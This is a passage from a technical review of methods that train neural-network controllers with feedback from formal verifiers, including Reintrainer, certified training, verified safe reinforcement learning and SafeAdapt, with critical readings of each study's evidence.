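The measurement works by weakening the property until it holds. Suppose the property requires the network's output N(x) to be above 0 for every positive input x, and the verifier finds a violation. The program then tries a weaker requirement, such as N(x) > −10. If the verifier proves that one, the program searches between −10 and 0 for the strictest limit that still holds. If even −10 fails, it widens the search to −40. Yang and colleagues call the point where the answer changes from proved to violated a breakpoint, and define the gap as

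g(φ, N) = min |φ[z] − φ′[z]|

Here φ is the original property, φ′ is a version of it at a breakpoint, and z is the one number the program varies, in this case the output limit. The minimum is over all breakpoints found. If the strictest version that holds is N(x) > −5, the gap is |0 − (−5)| = 5. If further training brings the limit to −2, the gap falls to 2.

Each step of the search requires a complete verification. Locating the limit between −10 and 0 to within 0.1 takes about seven halvings, although the program can skip some by jumping to the value in a counterexample.

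For an output limit like this one, the gap is the size of the worst violation, which Boetius and colleagues had one of their verifiers search for. Unlike a pass or fail result, the gap measures progress in controllers that have not yet passed. However, it doesn't measure how many states violate the property. An output of −5 at a few inputs gives a gap of 5, while an output of −2 at every positive input gives a gap of only 2.

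The measure is less meaningful when the controller chooses among separate actions, because there is no output limit to relax. By default, the program instead raises the lower limit of the first state variable until the property holds. One of the mountain-car properties forbids the controller from pushing left when the position is between −0.6 and −0.4 and the velocity is between 0.03 and 0.07. If a controller violates this property only near position −0.59, raising the limit by about 0.01 is enough. A controller that violates it only near −0.41 gets a gap of about 0.19, even if its mistake is no more serious.

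### Turning the measurement into a reward

Reintrainer subtracts a penalty from the reward when the controller violates the property during training, and adds a bonus when it satisfies the property. The penalty is larger when the state lies deeper inside the region that the property covers. For example, pushing the car left at position −0.5 gets a larger penalty than pushing it left at −0.41, because from −0.41 a small change in position would take the car out of the region. Reintrainer also gives more weight to the state variables that most affect the network's output near the edge of the region. For properties that span several steps, it applies part of the penalty to earlier steps.

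The gap scales the whole adjustment. In their experiments on the pendulum, Yang and colleagues multiplied it by

1 / (1 + e^(−g))

This factor is 0.99 for a gap of 5, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.5 for a gap of zero. The penalty therefore shrinks as the controller gets closer to satisfying the property, so training can put more weight on the task. The effect is mild, since reducing the gap from 5 to 2 lowers the penalty by only 11 per cent.

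Penalising violations according to depth gives training little reason to remove those at the edges of the property's region, because the penalty falls to zero at most edges. The property applies just as strictly there, so the verifier will still find these violations. Reintrainer also adds counterexamples to the training data when training produces few violations but the verifier still finds some, which may help.

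Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that the adjustment does not change which controller is best, but the proof fails. It relies on a known theorem about rewards of the form γψ(s′) − ψ(s), where ψ depends only on the state. Reintrainer's adjustment doesn't fit this form, because whether it is a penalty or a bonus depends on the action. For single-step properties, the program adds the penalty directly, without taking a difference between successive states. The proof's failure is not a practical defect, because if the controller with the highest ordinary reward violates the property, the adjustment has to change which controller is best. Otherwise, successful training will lead back to the violation.

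### The re-test of Trainify

Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training, Trainify and Reintrainer on the same six tasks, with two network sizes for Tora. They checked the final controllers with their own tool, Reinfier, which runs several existing verifiers. The times below are in seconds and include Reintrainer's verification during training.

| Task | Ordinary training | Trainify | Reintrainer | Time, ordinary | Time, Reintrainer |
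|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | fails | fails | passes | 197 | 878 |
| CartPole | fails | fails | passes | 60 | 192 |
| Pendulum | passes | passes | passes | 150 | 809 |
| B1 | passes | passes | passes | 80 | 84 |
| B2 | passes | passes | passes | 54 | 140 |
| Tora, layers of 100 | fails | fails | passes | 33 | 491 |
| Tora, layers of 200 | fails | fails | passes | 48 | 751 |

Trainify gave the same result as ordinary training in all seven cases. On the mountain car, CartPole and the pendulum, Yang and colleagues also ran Trainify with the settings they had tuned for ordinary training, and the results did not change. Taken at face value, the table suggests that Trainify's cycle adds nothing to ordinary training.

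A plausible reason for this is that Trainify leaves the reward unchanged, so a finer grid lets the controller satisfy the property but gives it no incentive to do so. Most of the properties in the original study restated the goal of the task, such as reaching the hilltop or keeping the pole up, which the reward already encouraged. In the re-test, the mountain-car property forbade one action in a particular situation and the CartPole property required one, and the reward encourages such choices less directly. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that Trainify lacks a mechanism to discourage unwanted actions.

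But this argument doesn't explain how the failed controllers came about. Trainify should stop only when its own verifier has proved the properties, but its runs may have reached a time limit first, or the two verifiers may have disagreed. Trainify may also have trained with different properties from those in the final check. Yang and colleagues mention that its code contains the properties as fixed conditions rather than reading them from formulas, and the *Trainify* entry in ProVerB, a catalogue of verification tools, also describes the input as apparently hard-coded. Yang and colleagues do not say which explanation applies.

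Coding properties by hand can also lead to mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that the published results of an earlier tool, whiRL, listed a false property of an Internet congestion controller as proved. The developers of whiRL confirmed the mistake, which Yang and colleagues attribute to an incorrect encoding of the property.

Other results also differ between the two studies, and neither method explains why. For Tora, both studies required the system to stay within limits of 1.5 and used the same two network sizes, and Yang and colleagues took their training settings from the Trainify study. Yet Verisig 2.0 had proved the original property for both ordinary controllers, while both failed in the re-test. On B2, the ordinary controller with two layers of 20 neurons missed its target in simulation in the first study but passed verification in the second. The original Tora property covered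 a limited number of steps, which may explain part of the difference, as may chance in training.

On the pendulum task, Trainify's average reward in the original study was −131, slightly better than the −133 of ordinary training. In the re-test it was −329, compared with −143 for ordinary training. The network was different, but a drop this large suggests that the re-test did not reproduce Trainify well. Yang and colleagues were testing Trainify as a rival to their own system, so they had less reason than its creators to make it perform well.

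They also do not state how many controllers they trained for each table entry. Their averages and standard deviations come from 100 test runs of the final controllers, so each entry may rest on a single training run. Reintrainer and ordinary training differ in four of the seven cases, all in Reintrainer's favour. If the two methods were equally likely to pass, all four differences would favour Reintrainer by chance one time in 16. That figure assumes independent cases, but the two Tora cases are not really independent. Reintrainer stops only when its verifier passes the controller, so its perfect score is less informative than a count of unfinished runs, which they do not report.

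### Whether the cycle or the reward made the difference

Reintrainer combines several changes, and Yang and colleagues tested some of them separately. They trained pendulum controllers 20 times with each of six versions of the reward and measured the average reward over 100 test runs.

| Version | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −146.5 | 7.4 |
| Fixed penalty for each violation | −153.7 | 6.9 |
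| Penalty based on simple distance | −152.9 | 10.6 |
| Penalty based on normalised distance | −148.6 | 10.4 |
| The same, weighted by the network's sensitivity | −151.9 | 9.7 |
| The same, also scaled by the gap | −144.8 | 9.6 |

The version with the gap clearly earned more than the one with a fixed penalty. It led the version with normalised distance, which needs no information from the verifier, by 3.8 (standard error about 3.2), and ordinary training by 1.7 (standard error 2.7). These two leads could easily be due to chance, although Yang and colleagues present the second as evidence that their method outperforms ordinary training.

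More importantly, the experiment doesn't show what makes controllers pass verification. Yang and colleagues chose the pendulum because it was the only task with large differences in reward, but ordinary training already satisfied the property there. They did not report how often each version passed verification or how many rounds it took. The results suggest that the gap may help limit the loss of reward, but leave open whether it helps satisfy the property.

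The training records give some clues about why only Reintrainer passed in four cases. On the mountain car, it used 100,000 training steps and ordinary training used 120,000, so longer training can't explain its success. Ordinary training produced 117 violations, so a penalty would have applied many times. The shaped reward could have been enough without a verifier, because a program can check a single-step property at each state the car visits.

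CartPole gives better evidence that the verifier helps. The property covers a cart near the left edge that is moving right while its pole tips far to the right. Ordinary training recorded no violations of it, so a penalty alone would have had no effect, yet the final controller failed the check. Reintrainer recorded 15 violations, and Yang and colleagues cite this task as one where the program can add its own counterexamples. Those counterexamples probably explain why Reintrainer did better, although it also trained for 75,000 steps instead of 40,000.

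The improvement on Tora is harder to explain. Reintrainer and ordinary training both used 9,600 steps, and neither recorded any violations. The penalty apparently never applied, so the improvement must have come from the bonus for satisfying the property, some other part of the system, or chance.

Two further controls would help to separate these causes. One would train with the same penalties but use the verifier only at the end. The other would repeat ordinary training for the same total time. On Tora, one Reintrainer run took about as long as 15 ordinary training runs, not counting the time to verify their results. If each ordinary run had a one-in-ten chance of passing verification, 15 runs would produce at least one verified controller 79 per cent of the time.

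## Training against the verifier's own bounds

Reintrainer measures how far a controller is from passing, but this measurement doesn't identify which parameters to change. Many verifiers bound a network's output using simple arithmetic on its weights, and that arithmetic is differentiable, like the network itself. Training can therefore improve the bound directly, which researchers call certified training.

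### An interval bound and its gradient

The two-parameter controller u(x) = w·x − v·ReLU(x − 1) is small enough that this can be done by hand. For x between 0 and 2, x equals ReLU(x), so the controller is a layer of two ReLU units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), with output weights w and −v. Property B requires u(x) ≤ 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 2.

Interval bound propagation tracks the range of each unit separately. As x goes from 1.5 to 2, the first unit ranges from 1.5 to 2 and the second from 0.5 to 1. An upper bound on the output takes the top of a unit's range where its weight is positive and the bottom where its weight is negative:

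U = 2w − 0.5v

In a larger network, the same rule computes each unit's range from the ranges in the previous layer, and ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero.

With w = 1 and v = 2.2, U is 0.9, although the highest actual output is 0.4. The bound combines the first unit's value at x = 2 with the second unit's value at x = 1.5, and these two values never occur together. Halving the interval lowers the bound to 0.65, and halving each half lowers it to 0.525.

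*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes a verifier that loses less information by expressing the output as a linear function of the input wherever it can. In the two-unit example, both units are on throughout the interval, so the output is (w − v)x + v and the bound is exactly 0.4. If a unit switches on or off within the interval, the verifier encloses that unit's output between two straight lines, which loosens the bound somewhat. Computing such a bound takes about as long as computing a gradient. If the bound for a region is inconclusive, the verifier splits the region.

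Both kinds of bound have a gradient. U rises by 2 per unit of w and falls by 0.5 per unit of v, so training that lowers U will reduce w and raise v. A suitable loss is ReLU(U − 0.4), which is zero once U is 0.4 or less. Since U is at least as high as the output at every state from 1.5 to 2, a loss of zero means B holds at all of them. Retraining on a counterexample at x = 1.55 lowers the output there, but B may still fail at x = 1.5.

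Lowering the bound also makes the controller easier to verify. With these values of w and v, the highest actual output is 1.5w − 0.5v, and U exceeds it by 0.5w. Reducing w therefore lowers the worst output and narrows the gap between that output and the bound. If the bound were exact, its gradient would equal the gradient at the worst counterexample.

Training against a loose bound can produce a more cautious controller than the property requires. Property A requires an output of at least 0.5 for every x from 0.5 to 1, so w must be at least 1. With w = 1, property B holds when v ≥ 2.2, but the interval bound proves it only when v ≥ 3.2. Raising v from 2.2 to 3.2 lowers the output at x = 2 from −0.2 to −1.2, which would reduce the reward if the task called for an output near zero. Smaller intervals or linear bounds reduce this loss.

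### Certified training for Lyapunov functions

According to the tutorial, retraining on counterexamples typically needs a specially prepared starting point, and the final network may be hard to verify. The tutorial describes networks from certified training as "much easier to verify" and supports this with one comparison, in which certified training made verification five times faster for a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane (the 2D quadrotor).

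The underlying experiment comes from Shi, Hsieh and Zhang (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound*. They train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, starting from random weights. The proof covers the states in a fixed region where V is below a threshold ρ. From each of these states, V must fall by at least a fixed fraction in one step, and the next state must still lie in the region. A single bound for the whole region would be far too loose, so the method works on boxes:

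1. Divide the region into a grid of boxes.
2. Compute an upper bound on the violation in each box, and change the parameters to lower the average, counting a box as zero if it passes with a small margin.
3. Split every box that still fails in two, along the state variable that lowers the loss most.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until training ends, then run the full verifier, which can split the boxes further.

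The loss has two more terms. One penalises the worst of the actual violations found by searching the boxes, so the method still uses counterexamples alongside the verifier's bounds. The other applies when too few sampled states have V below ρ. Without this term, training could satisfy the condition by shrinking the set of states that the proof has to cover.

The set shrank in this way on the quadrotor even with this term, when Shi and colleagues fixed all the boxes in advance instead of splitting them during training. 99.95 per cent of the boxes passed, but nearly all of these lay outside the set, where the condition does not apply. Only 38 per cent of the boxes that might lie inside it passed. The set had a volume of 0.08, compared with 54.4 for the normal method, and the full verifier could not verify it. The share of boxes that pass can therefore be a very misleading measure of progress.

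Shi and two colleagues compared their method with a counterexample method they had helped Lujie Yang and others develop. Both methods used the same network designs. On the quadrotor, certified training cut verification time from 1.1 hours to 11.5 minutes, and the verified region was 16 times as large. On a pendulum with a strong motor, the verified region roughly doubled, from 239 to 495, but verification took about half a minute with either method. Shi and colleagues explain that the verifier spends much of its time starting up on such easy problems.

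But training can take longer, as it did on three of the five systems below. Another timing comparison in the paper gives an even shorter verification time for the quadrotor but also includes training time.

| System | Training, counterexamples | Verification, counterexamples | Training, certified | Verification, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 min | 33 s | 1.7 min | 1.8 s |
| Pendulum, state estimated | 7.3 min | 94 s | 11.8 min | 5.3 s |
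| Path tracking | 12.4 min | 39 s | 3.3 min | 3.0 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 8.1 min | 1.1 hours | 1.5 hours | 49 s |
| 2D quadrotor, state estimated | 7.5 min | 8.9 hours | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours |

In the rows marked "state estimated", the controller has to estimate part of the state from sensor readings. Verification was faster on all five systems, but total time fell on only three. On the ordinary quadrotor, the total rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. The benefit to a train-and-verify cycle depends on how often it has to verify.

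These figures do not show how often training succeeds. In the study of two-stage training with Zubov's theorem, Li and colleagues ran both methods with five random seeds per system. The region sizes below are average volumes.

| System | Successes, counterexamples | Successes, certified | Region, counterexamples | Region, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.4 | 20.2 |
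| Double integrator | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 18.2 | 130 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 70.6 | 488 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 217 | 306 |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Path tracking, narrow steering limit | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 14.9 | 12.5 |
| 2D quadrotor | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2.3 | 44.5 |

Certified training produced larger regions than counterexample training on five of the seven systems. It succeeded in fewer runs, 25 of 35 compared with 30 of 35, but that difference could be due to chance. For the quadrotor, the test was a gradient search for violations rather than a proof.

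The two-stage method, which retrains on counterexamples from a better starting point, produced larger regions than either of the other two methods on all seven systems. On the pendulum with the strong motor, its region averaged 2,947. The other two methods could not have reached that size because they trained within a fixed region of 576, most of which certified training already covered. The starting point and the choice of training region can therefore matter more than whether the feedback consists of bounds or counterexamples.

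These comparisons are not independent of one another, because Huan Zhang co-authored the tutorial, both comparisons and the counterexample method they used as a baseline.

### Estimating the gradient by running the verifier

Some verifiers compute the set of states that a system can reach but provide no gradient. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, estimated a gradient by changing the parameters slightly in opposite directions and verifying both versions. They used the verifier's results to guide every update because, they wrote, tuning often affects a controller's properties unpredictably. They made this point a year before Jin and colleagues and cited the same study by Henderson and colleagues.

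They scored each controller by the position of its reachable set. If the set stays clear of the unsafe region, the safety score d is the squared distance between them. If they overlap, d is minus the size of the overlap. A similar score measures how well the set reaches the goal. For a change p in the parameters θ, the estimated slope is

(d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a car following another car and on the Van der Pol oscillator. The following car starts 122 to 124 metres behind the one in front and is closing in. It must not come within 120 metres, and must then settle about 150 metres behind at the same speed. They compared the method with DDPG, a standard DRL algorithm, and calculated success rates from 500 simulated starts.

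| Task and method | Updates | Stayed safe | Reached the goal | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, DDPG | about 13,600 | 99.8% | 99.8% | unknown |
| Car, distance score | 62 | 100% | 100% | proved |
| Oscillator, DDPG | about 13,700 | 100% | 79.2% | unknown |
| Oscillator, distance score | 65 | 100% | 100% | proved |

A second score, based on the Wasserstein distance (the least effort needed to move one distribution onto another), gave similar results with 64 and 55 updates.

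The update counts exaggerate the advantage over DDPG, because a DDPG update involves no verification and so takes less time. On the oscillator, each update with the Wasserstein score took about 86 seconds, and training took 55 updates, or 79 minutes. With tighter reachable sets, each update took 115 seconds but moved the controller in a better direction, so training needed only about 40 updates and took about the same total time, 77 minutes.

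The controllers were also tiny. The car's had two parameters, and the oscillator's had two hidden neurons. DDPG failed to learn a controller of the car's two-parameter form and used a network with ten hidden neurons. Measuring each parameter's slope separately would be impractical for larger networks. The mountain-car controller has 337 parameters, so one update would take 674 verifications, or about 84 days at three hours each. Changing all the parameters at once takes two verifications but gives a noisier update direction.

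Loose bounds can also leave training with no indication of how to change the parameters. When Wang and colleagues tried to train a neural network for the car over 75 steps, the computed reachable set became so loose that changing the parameters might not affect it. They instead used a neural network for the first 6 steps, to avoid the unsafe region, and a linear controller for the next 50.

### Proving safety over a lengthening horizon

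In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) combine a bound with an ordinary DRL reward. Their property is that the system stays safe for the first K steps from every permitted starting state. They represent the controlled system as a small ReLU network too, so K steps of controller and system form one deep network that the verifier can bound.

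The bound enters the loss through the predicted range of each position. Suppose an obstacle occupies positions 1 to 2 and the verifier computes that a vehicle can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2. The penalty multiplies the distance by which the range extends past the near edge of the obstacle by its distance from the far edge:

(1.2 − 1) × (2 − 0.4) = 0.32

The penalty falls to zero once the top of the range drops to 1. Its gradient therefore pushes the whole computed range away from the obstacle, including positions that no sampled run has reached.

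Bounds over many steps are loose at first, so Wu and colleagues train for safety at step 1, then step 2, and so on up to step K. At each stage, they store the starting regions that came close to violating safety and keep them in the loss, because training for step 20 could otherwise undo the safety of step 10.

If the proof still fails for some starting states at the end, Wu and colleagues keep the controller for the states where the proof succeeded and train copies for the rest. At run time, the starting state determines which controller to use. This prevents regressions in the states already proved, because their controller no longer changes.

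They compared their method with five algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, none of which trains against a verifier. The table shows the share of the starting region that the verifier could prove safe for K steps, and the average reward. The best baseline can differ between columns.

| Task | K | Proved safe, bound training | Proved safe, best baseline | Reward, bound training | Reward, best baseline |
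|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 100% | 99.8% | 214 | 383 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 100% | 82.6% | 401 | 393 |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 100% | 60.4% | 401 | 411 |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 100% | 57.1% | 364 | 374 |
| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 15 | 100% | 41.1% | 122 | 145 |

The perfect scores partly reflect the choice of K, since Wu and colleagues aimed for the longest horizon they could verify. They also report proofs for horizons up to ten times as long as the baselines', counting a horizon only if the proof covers every starting state. In lane following, the best baseline was already provably safe for 80 steps from 99.8 per cent of the starting region, so the tenfold difference depends on the last 0.2 per cent. Wu and colleagues' controller closed that gap, but its reward was 44 per cent lower.

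A failed proof often reflected loose bounds rather than unsafe behaviour. With moving obstacles, the verifier could not prove any starting region safe for one baseline drone controller, yet that controller stayed safe from 99.6 per cent of ten million sampled starts. On other tasks, the controllers trained with bounds behaved better. In simulated runs of 500 steps, the best baseline for the 3D drone stayed safe from 88.3 per cent of starts, while the controller trained with bounds had no violations.

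Part of this advantage may come from extra training, because the method begins with a controller that a safe-RL algorithm has already trained. Wu and colleagues did not test the same extra training without the bound. They did test the method with a single controller instead of several, and the provably safe share was 97.6 per cent for the 2D drone with fixed obstacles, 96.9 per cent with moving ones and 74.7 per cent for the 3D drone. All three are well above the best baselines, so using several controllers accounts for only part of the improvement.

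The other ablation tested incremental verification, which computes the reachable range for a few steps and uses the result as the starting range for the next few. For 20-step lane following, 20 passes of training on one region took 24.8 seconds with this technique and 185.5 seconds without it. For 5 steps, the times were almost equal. The technique is somewhat less accurate, because each new starting range can include combinations of values that the system cannot reach. The gradient also covers only the last few steps, so it leaves out how the parameters affected the earlier ones.

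The proofs cover short periods. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds for the drones, so 50 steps are one second of flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. The proofs also apply to a ReLU network used in place of the drone, which has two layers of 6 neurons in the 2D tasks and two layers of 16 in the 3D task. They don't cover any difference between that network and a real drone.

### How far a gradient makes updates predictable

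Jin and colleagues object that parameter changes have unpredictable effects. A differentiable bound partly addresses this objection because it shows how a sufficiently small change in each parameter will affect the guarantee for a whole set of states. The effects can still be hard to predict because training takes steps of finite size and often has to satisfy several properties at once.

Suppose the two-parameter controller is trained on a loss that adds A's shortfall, 0.5 − 0.5w, to the excess in B's interval bound, 2w − 0.5v − 0.4, and counts either as zero when it is negative. Training starts at w = 0.9 and v = 2 and takes gradient steps of size 0.1.

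| Updates | w | v | A's shortfall | Excess in B's bound | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.05 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The first update more than halves the loss but makes A's violation worse. The second pushes B's bound far below its limit and worsens A's bound by as much as it improves B's. Steps that shrink at a suitable rate would eventually bring this loss to zero, because it is convex in w and v. Training several layers of a network does not guarantee this, because the bound then depends on products of weights from different layers.

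The gradient also carries no information about properties missing from the loss. Even for properties in the loss, a box that passed before an update can fail after it. Shi and colleagues report how many boxes passed at the end of training but not how many passed and then failed during training, which would have measured regressions directly.

Scaling is also difficult. Even with exact equations of motion and controllers with 8 neurons per layer, Shi and colleagues needed 34 million boxes by the end of training for the quadrotor, which has six state variables. About 12 per cent of these did not yet pass, and the full verifier had to split them further to complete the proof.

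## Keeping updates within a certified range of parameters

A differentiable bound helps training repair a failed property, but an update can still break a property that already held. To prevent this, a verifier can take a fixed list of inputs and try to prove the property for every network whose parameters lie within certain limits, whereas the usual check covers one network and a whole set of inputs. If the proof succeeds, the property will hold at the listed inputs after any update that keeps the parameters within those limits, without another check.

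### A certified box for two parameters

The earlier controller, u(x) = w·x − v·ReLU(x − 1), satisfies both of its properties when w = 1.1 and v = 2.8. Its lowest output for x from 0.5 to 1 is 0.55, and property A requires at least 0.5. Its highest output for x from 1.5 to 2 is 0.25, and property B allows at most 0.4.

Now let w lie anywhere from 1.05 to 1.15 and v anywhere from 2.65 to 2.95. Interval arithmetic works as it did for ranges of inputs, except that the ranges now belong to the weights. At x = 0.5 the second term is zero, so the output is 0.5w, which is at least 0.525. At x = 1.5 the calculation is:

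1.5w lies in [1.575, 1.725]

0.5v lies in [1.325, 1.475]

u(1.5) lies in [1.575 − 1.475, 1.725 − 1.325] = [0.1, 0.4]

For every controller in this box of parameters, the worst state is x = 0.5 for property A and x = 1.5 for property B. All of these controllers therefore satisfy both properties.

Suppose a training step moves the parameters to w = 1.3 and v = 2.7. This would break B, because the output at x = 1.5 would be 0.6. Clipping moves each parameter to the nearest value inside its limits, which gives w = 1.15 and v = 2.7. The output at x = 1.5 is then 0.375, and B still holds.

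No box with a larger area, centred on the starting values, would guarantee both properties. If w may move by a in either direction and v by b, property B requires b ≤ 0.3 − 3a, and the area of the box, 4ab, is then greatest at a = 0.05 and b = 0.15. Even so, the box excludes many controllers that satisfy both properties. One has w = 1.2 and v = 2.8, but clipping would pull its w back to 1.15. If a new task needed an output of 0.6 at x = 0.5, no controller in the box could produce it.

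### Finding a large box for a whole network

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for such regions in networks with many parameters. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected set of parameter values that includes the current ones and in which every network meets a stated requirement. The current parameters alone form such a domain but permit no updates, so the aim is to find the largest one. Because searching over regions of every shape is intractable, they mostly use boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each parameter.

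To bound the network's output over a box, they describe each range by its centre and radius. If a weight lies within rₐ of a, and the value it multiplies lies within r_b of b, the product lies within this distance of ab:

|a|·r_b + rₐ·|b| + rₐ·rₐ′, where rₐ′ = r_b

The ranges then pass from layer to layer as they do for inputs, and the whole calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network once.

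Deep networks are difficult because of the term |a|·r_b. Leeway in an early layer becomes part of r_b in the next layer, where the weights multiply it, and this repeats in every later layer. Leeway in the early layers therefore loosens the final bound the most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network, the early layers can end up practically frozen, with most of the freedom in the last layers.

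The search looks for the box that maximises

size of the box + λ(δ − E)

where E is the computed upper bound on the network's error rate anywhere in the box, δ is the highest error rate allowed, and λ sets how heavily a breach counts. The program alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting λ, which grows while E is above δ. The final box may still break the limit slightly, so a separate check has to certify it.

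The largest box is not always the most useful, because the search can gain volume by widening the limits on weights that hardly matter while keeping the important weights almost fixed. In one experiment, the boxes that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early in the search, although later ones were larger. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes throughout the search. During later training, they clip the parameters into the nearest saved box or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

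All their experiments use classifiers and require a minimum average accuracy on an earlier task. This is weaker than requiring a property to hold for every input, and an average also needs a margin for sampling error. Their formula gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 held-out examples at 99 per cent confidence.

In the main test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits two at a time. Its accuracy was generally competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee. For larger models, the updates changed only a small classifier at the end of the network.

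The box can make new learning much harder, especially when the next task is not known in advance. In the version of the digit test where the network must choose among all the digits it has met, a network confined to an ordinary box recognised the second pair only 20 per cent of the time. Using some data from the second pair to decide which weights would need to move, and freezing the other 82.5 per cent, raised accuracy on that pair to 73 per cent, averaged over 15 runs. The best choice of frozen weights made without such data gave about 39 per cent.

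Computing time was modest on this small network. Learning two pairs of digits took 43 seconds with the box, including 13 seconds to search for it, and 16 seconds with ordinary training.

With several requirements, each has its own box, and the parameters must stay where all the boxes overlap. The overlap can only shrink as requirements are added. If the data for the old requirements are still available, the program can instead compute a new box around the current parameters. In the two-parameter example, training could move the parameters to the corner at w = 1.15 and v = 2.95. The largest box around that point extends to w = 1.2, which the original box excluded.

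### SafeAdapt

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning. Matthew Wicker is an author of both papers. Their controller is safe on one task and has to learn another without becoming unsafe on the old one. Instead of an average accuracy, they require a safe action at every listed state. The method works as follows:

1. List every state of the old task in which some action could lead directly to an unsafe state. For each of these safety-critical states, list the safe actions.
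2. Check that the controller favours safe actions strongly enough in all of them. If it does not, stop.
3. Search for the largest box around the controller's parameters in which every controller passes the same check.
4. Train on the new task with PPO, and clip every parameter back into the box after each update.

The check needs a measure that changes smoothly, so that the search in line 3 has a gradient to follow. The network assigns a probability to each action, and in use the controller takes the most probable one. Anisimov and colleagues add up the probabilities of the safe actions and require the total to exceed

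M / (1 + M)

where M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the safe actions together need more than 75 per cent. At least one of them must then have more than 25 per cent, while the unsafe action has less, so the controller picks a safe one. The condition is stricter than necessary. If the only safe action has a probability of 40 per cent and two unsafe ones have 30 per cent each, the controller acts safely but fails the check.

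The researchers trained the starting controllers with PPO, then trained them further on the listed safe actions, aiming for a safe choice in every critical state.

They tested the method on two grid games. In Frozen Lake, which Raviv and colleagues also used, the new task moves the holes in the ice. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the new task rearranges the apples. Only the Frozen Lake network has an input that identifies the task, which should make it easier to keep the two behaviours separate.

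The comparison includes two other ways to learn the new task, unconstrained PPO and elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC penalises changes to parameters that were important for the old task but sets no fixed limit on those changes. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Game and method | Critical states with a safe action, old task | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
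|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before the update | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before the update | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple, unconstrained | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
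| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

These results are direct evidence of regression because the researchers checked a safety property at every critical state before and after training, which in a finite game amounts to verifying it. The studies of policy churn measured changed actions without checking any property. Every starting controller satisfied the property, but every unconstrained controller on Frozen Lake violated it after learning the new task. On a grid of 16 squares, 88 per cent must mean seven of eight critical states, so the property failed at only one. That one failure made nine in ten controllers unsafe on the old task.

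On Poisoned Apple, the baselines also no longer chose safe actions in some critical states, yet all their runs on the old task remained safe. The agent evidently never reached the affected states from its usual start. Checking every state revealed these regressions, which a simulation would have missed.

SafeAdapt had no safety regressions, as its proof guarantees, and it matched unconstrained training on both new tasks. Its lead over EWC on Poisoned Apple is weak evidence that it is the better method, because a single failed run could explain the gap. EWC's average and standard deviation match nine runs scoring 0.96 and one staying at −0.04. The guarantee covers only safety, and SafeAdapt's reward on the old apple task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as with unconstrained training.

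The share of regressions here is probably a poor guide to an ordinary train-and-verify cycle, which usually retrains on the same task. Moving the holes can make an action that was unsafe on the old task a good one on the new task, so training could reward undoing some of the old behaviour. Neither baseline received the list of safe actions. Continuing to train on that list alongside the new task might have prevented many of the regressions, though without a guarantee.

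Anisimov and colleagues also tried Frozen Lake on larger grids, with a different arrangement of holes.

| Grid | Safe critical states, unconstrained | Safe critical states, EWC | Safe critical states, SafeAdapt | New-task reward, SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 53% | 67% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6 by 6 | 52% | 74% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 8 by 8 | 49% | 79% | 100% | 0.88 |

Both baselines earned the full reward of 1.00 on the new task at every grid size. The drop to 0.88 on the largest grid may result from keeping the parameters inside the box, but it comes from very few runs. If each run either reaches the goal or fails, an average of 0.88 with the reported standard deviation of 0.33 fits seven successes in eight runs, although the paper reports ten runs.

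### What the guarantee requires

Someone has to label the unsafe combinations of state and action. This can be easy and does not require a full model of the task. On Frozen Lake, for example, stepping towards an adjacent hole is unsafe. Every critical state must also have at least one safe action, which is harder to ensure when a system has momentum. A car that is too close to a wall to brake in time has no safe action left. The earlier actions that brought it there would have to be labelled unsafe, and finding them requires an analysis over many steps.

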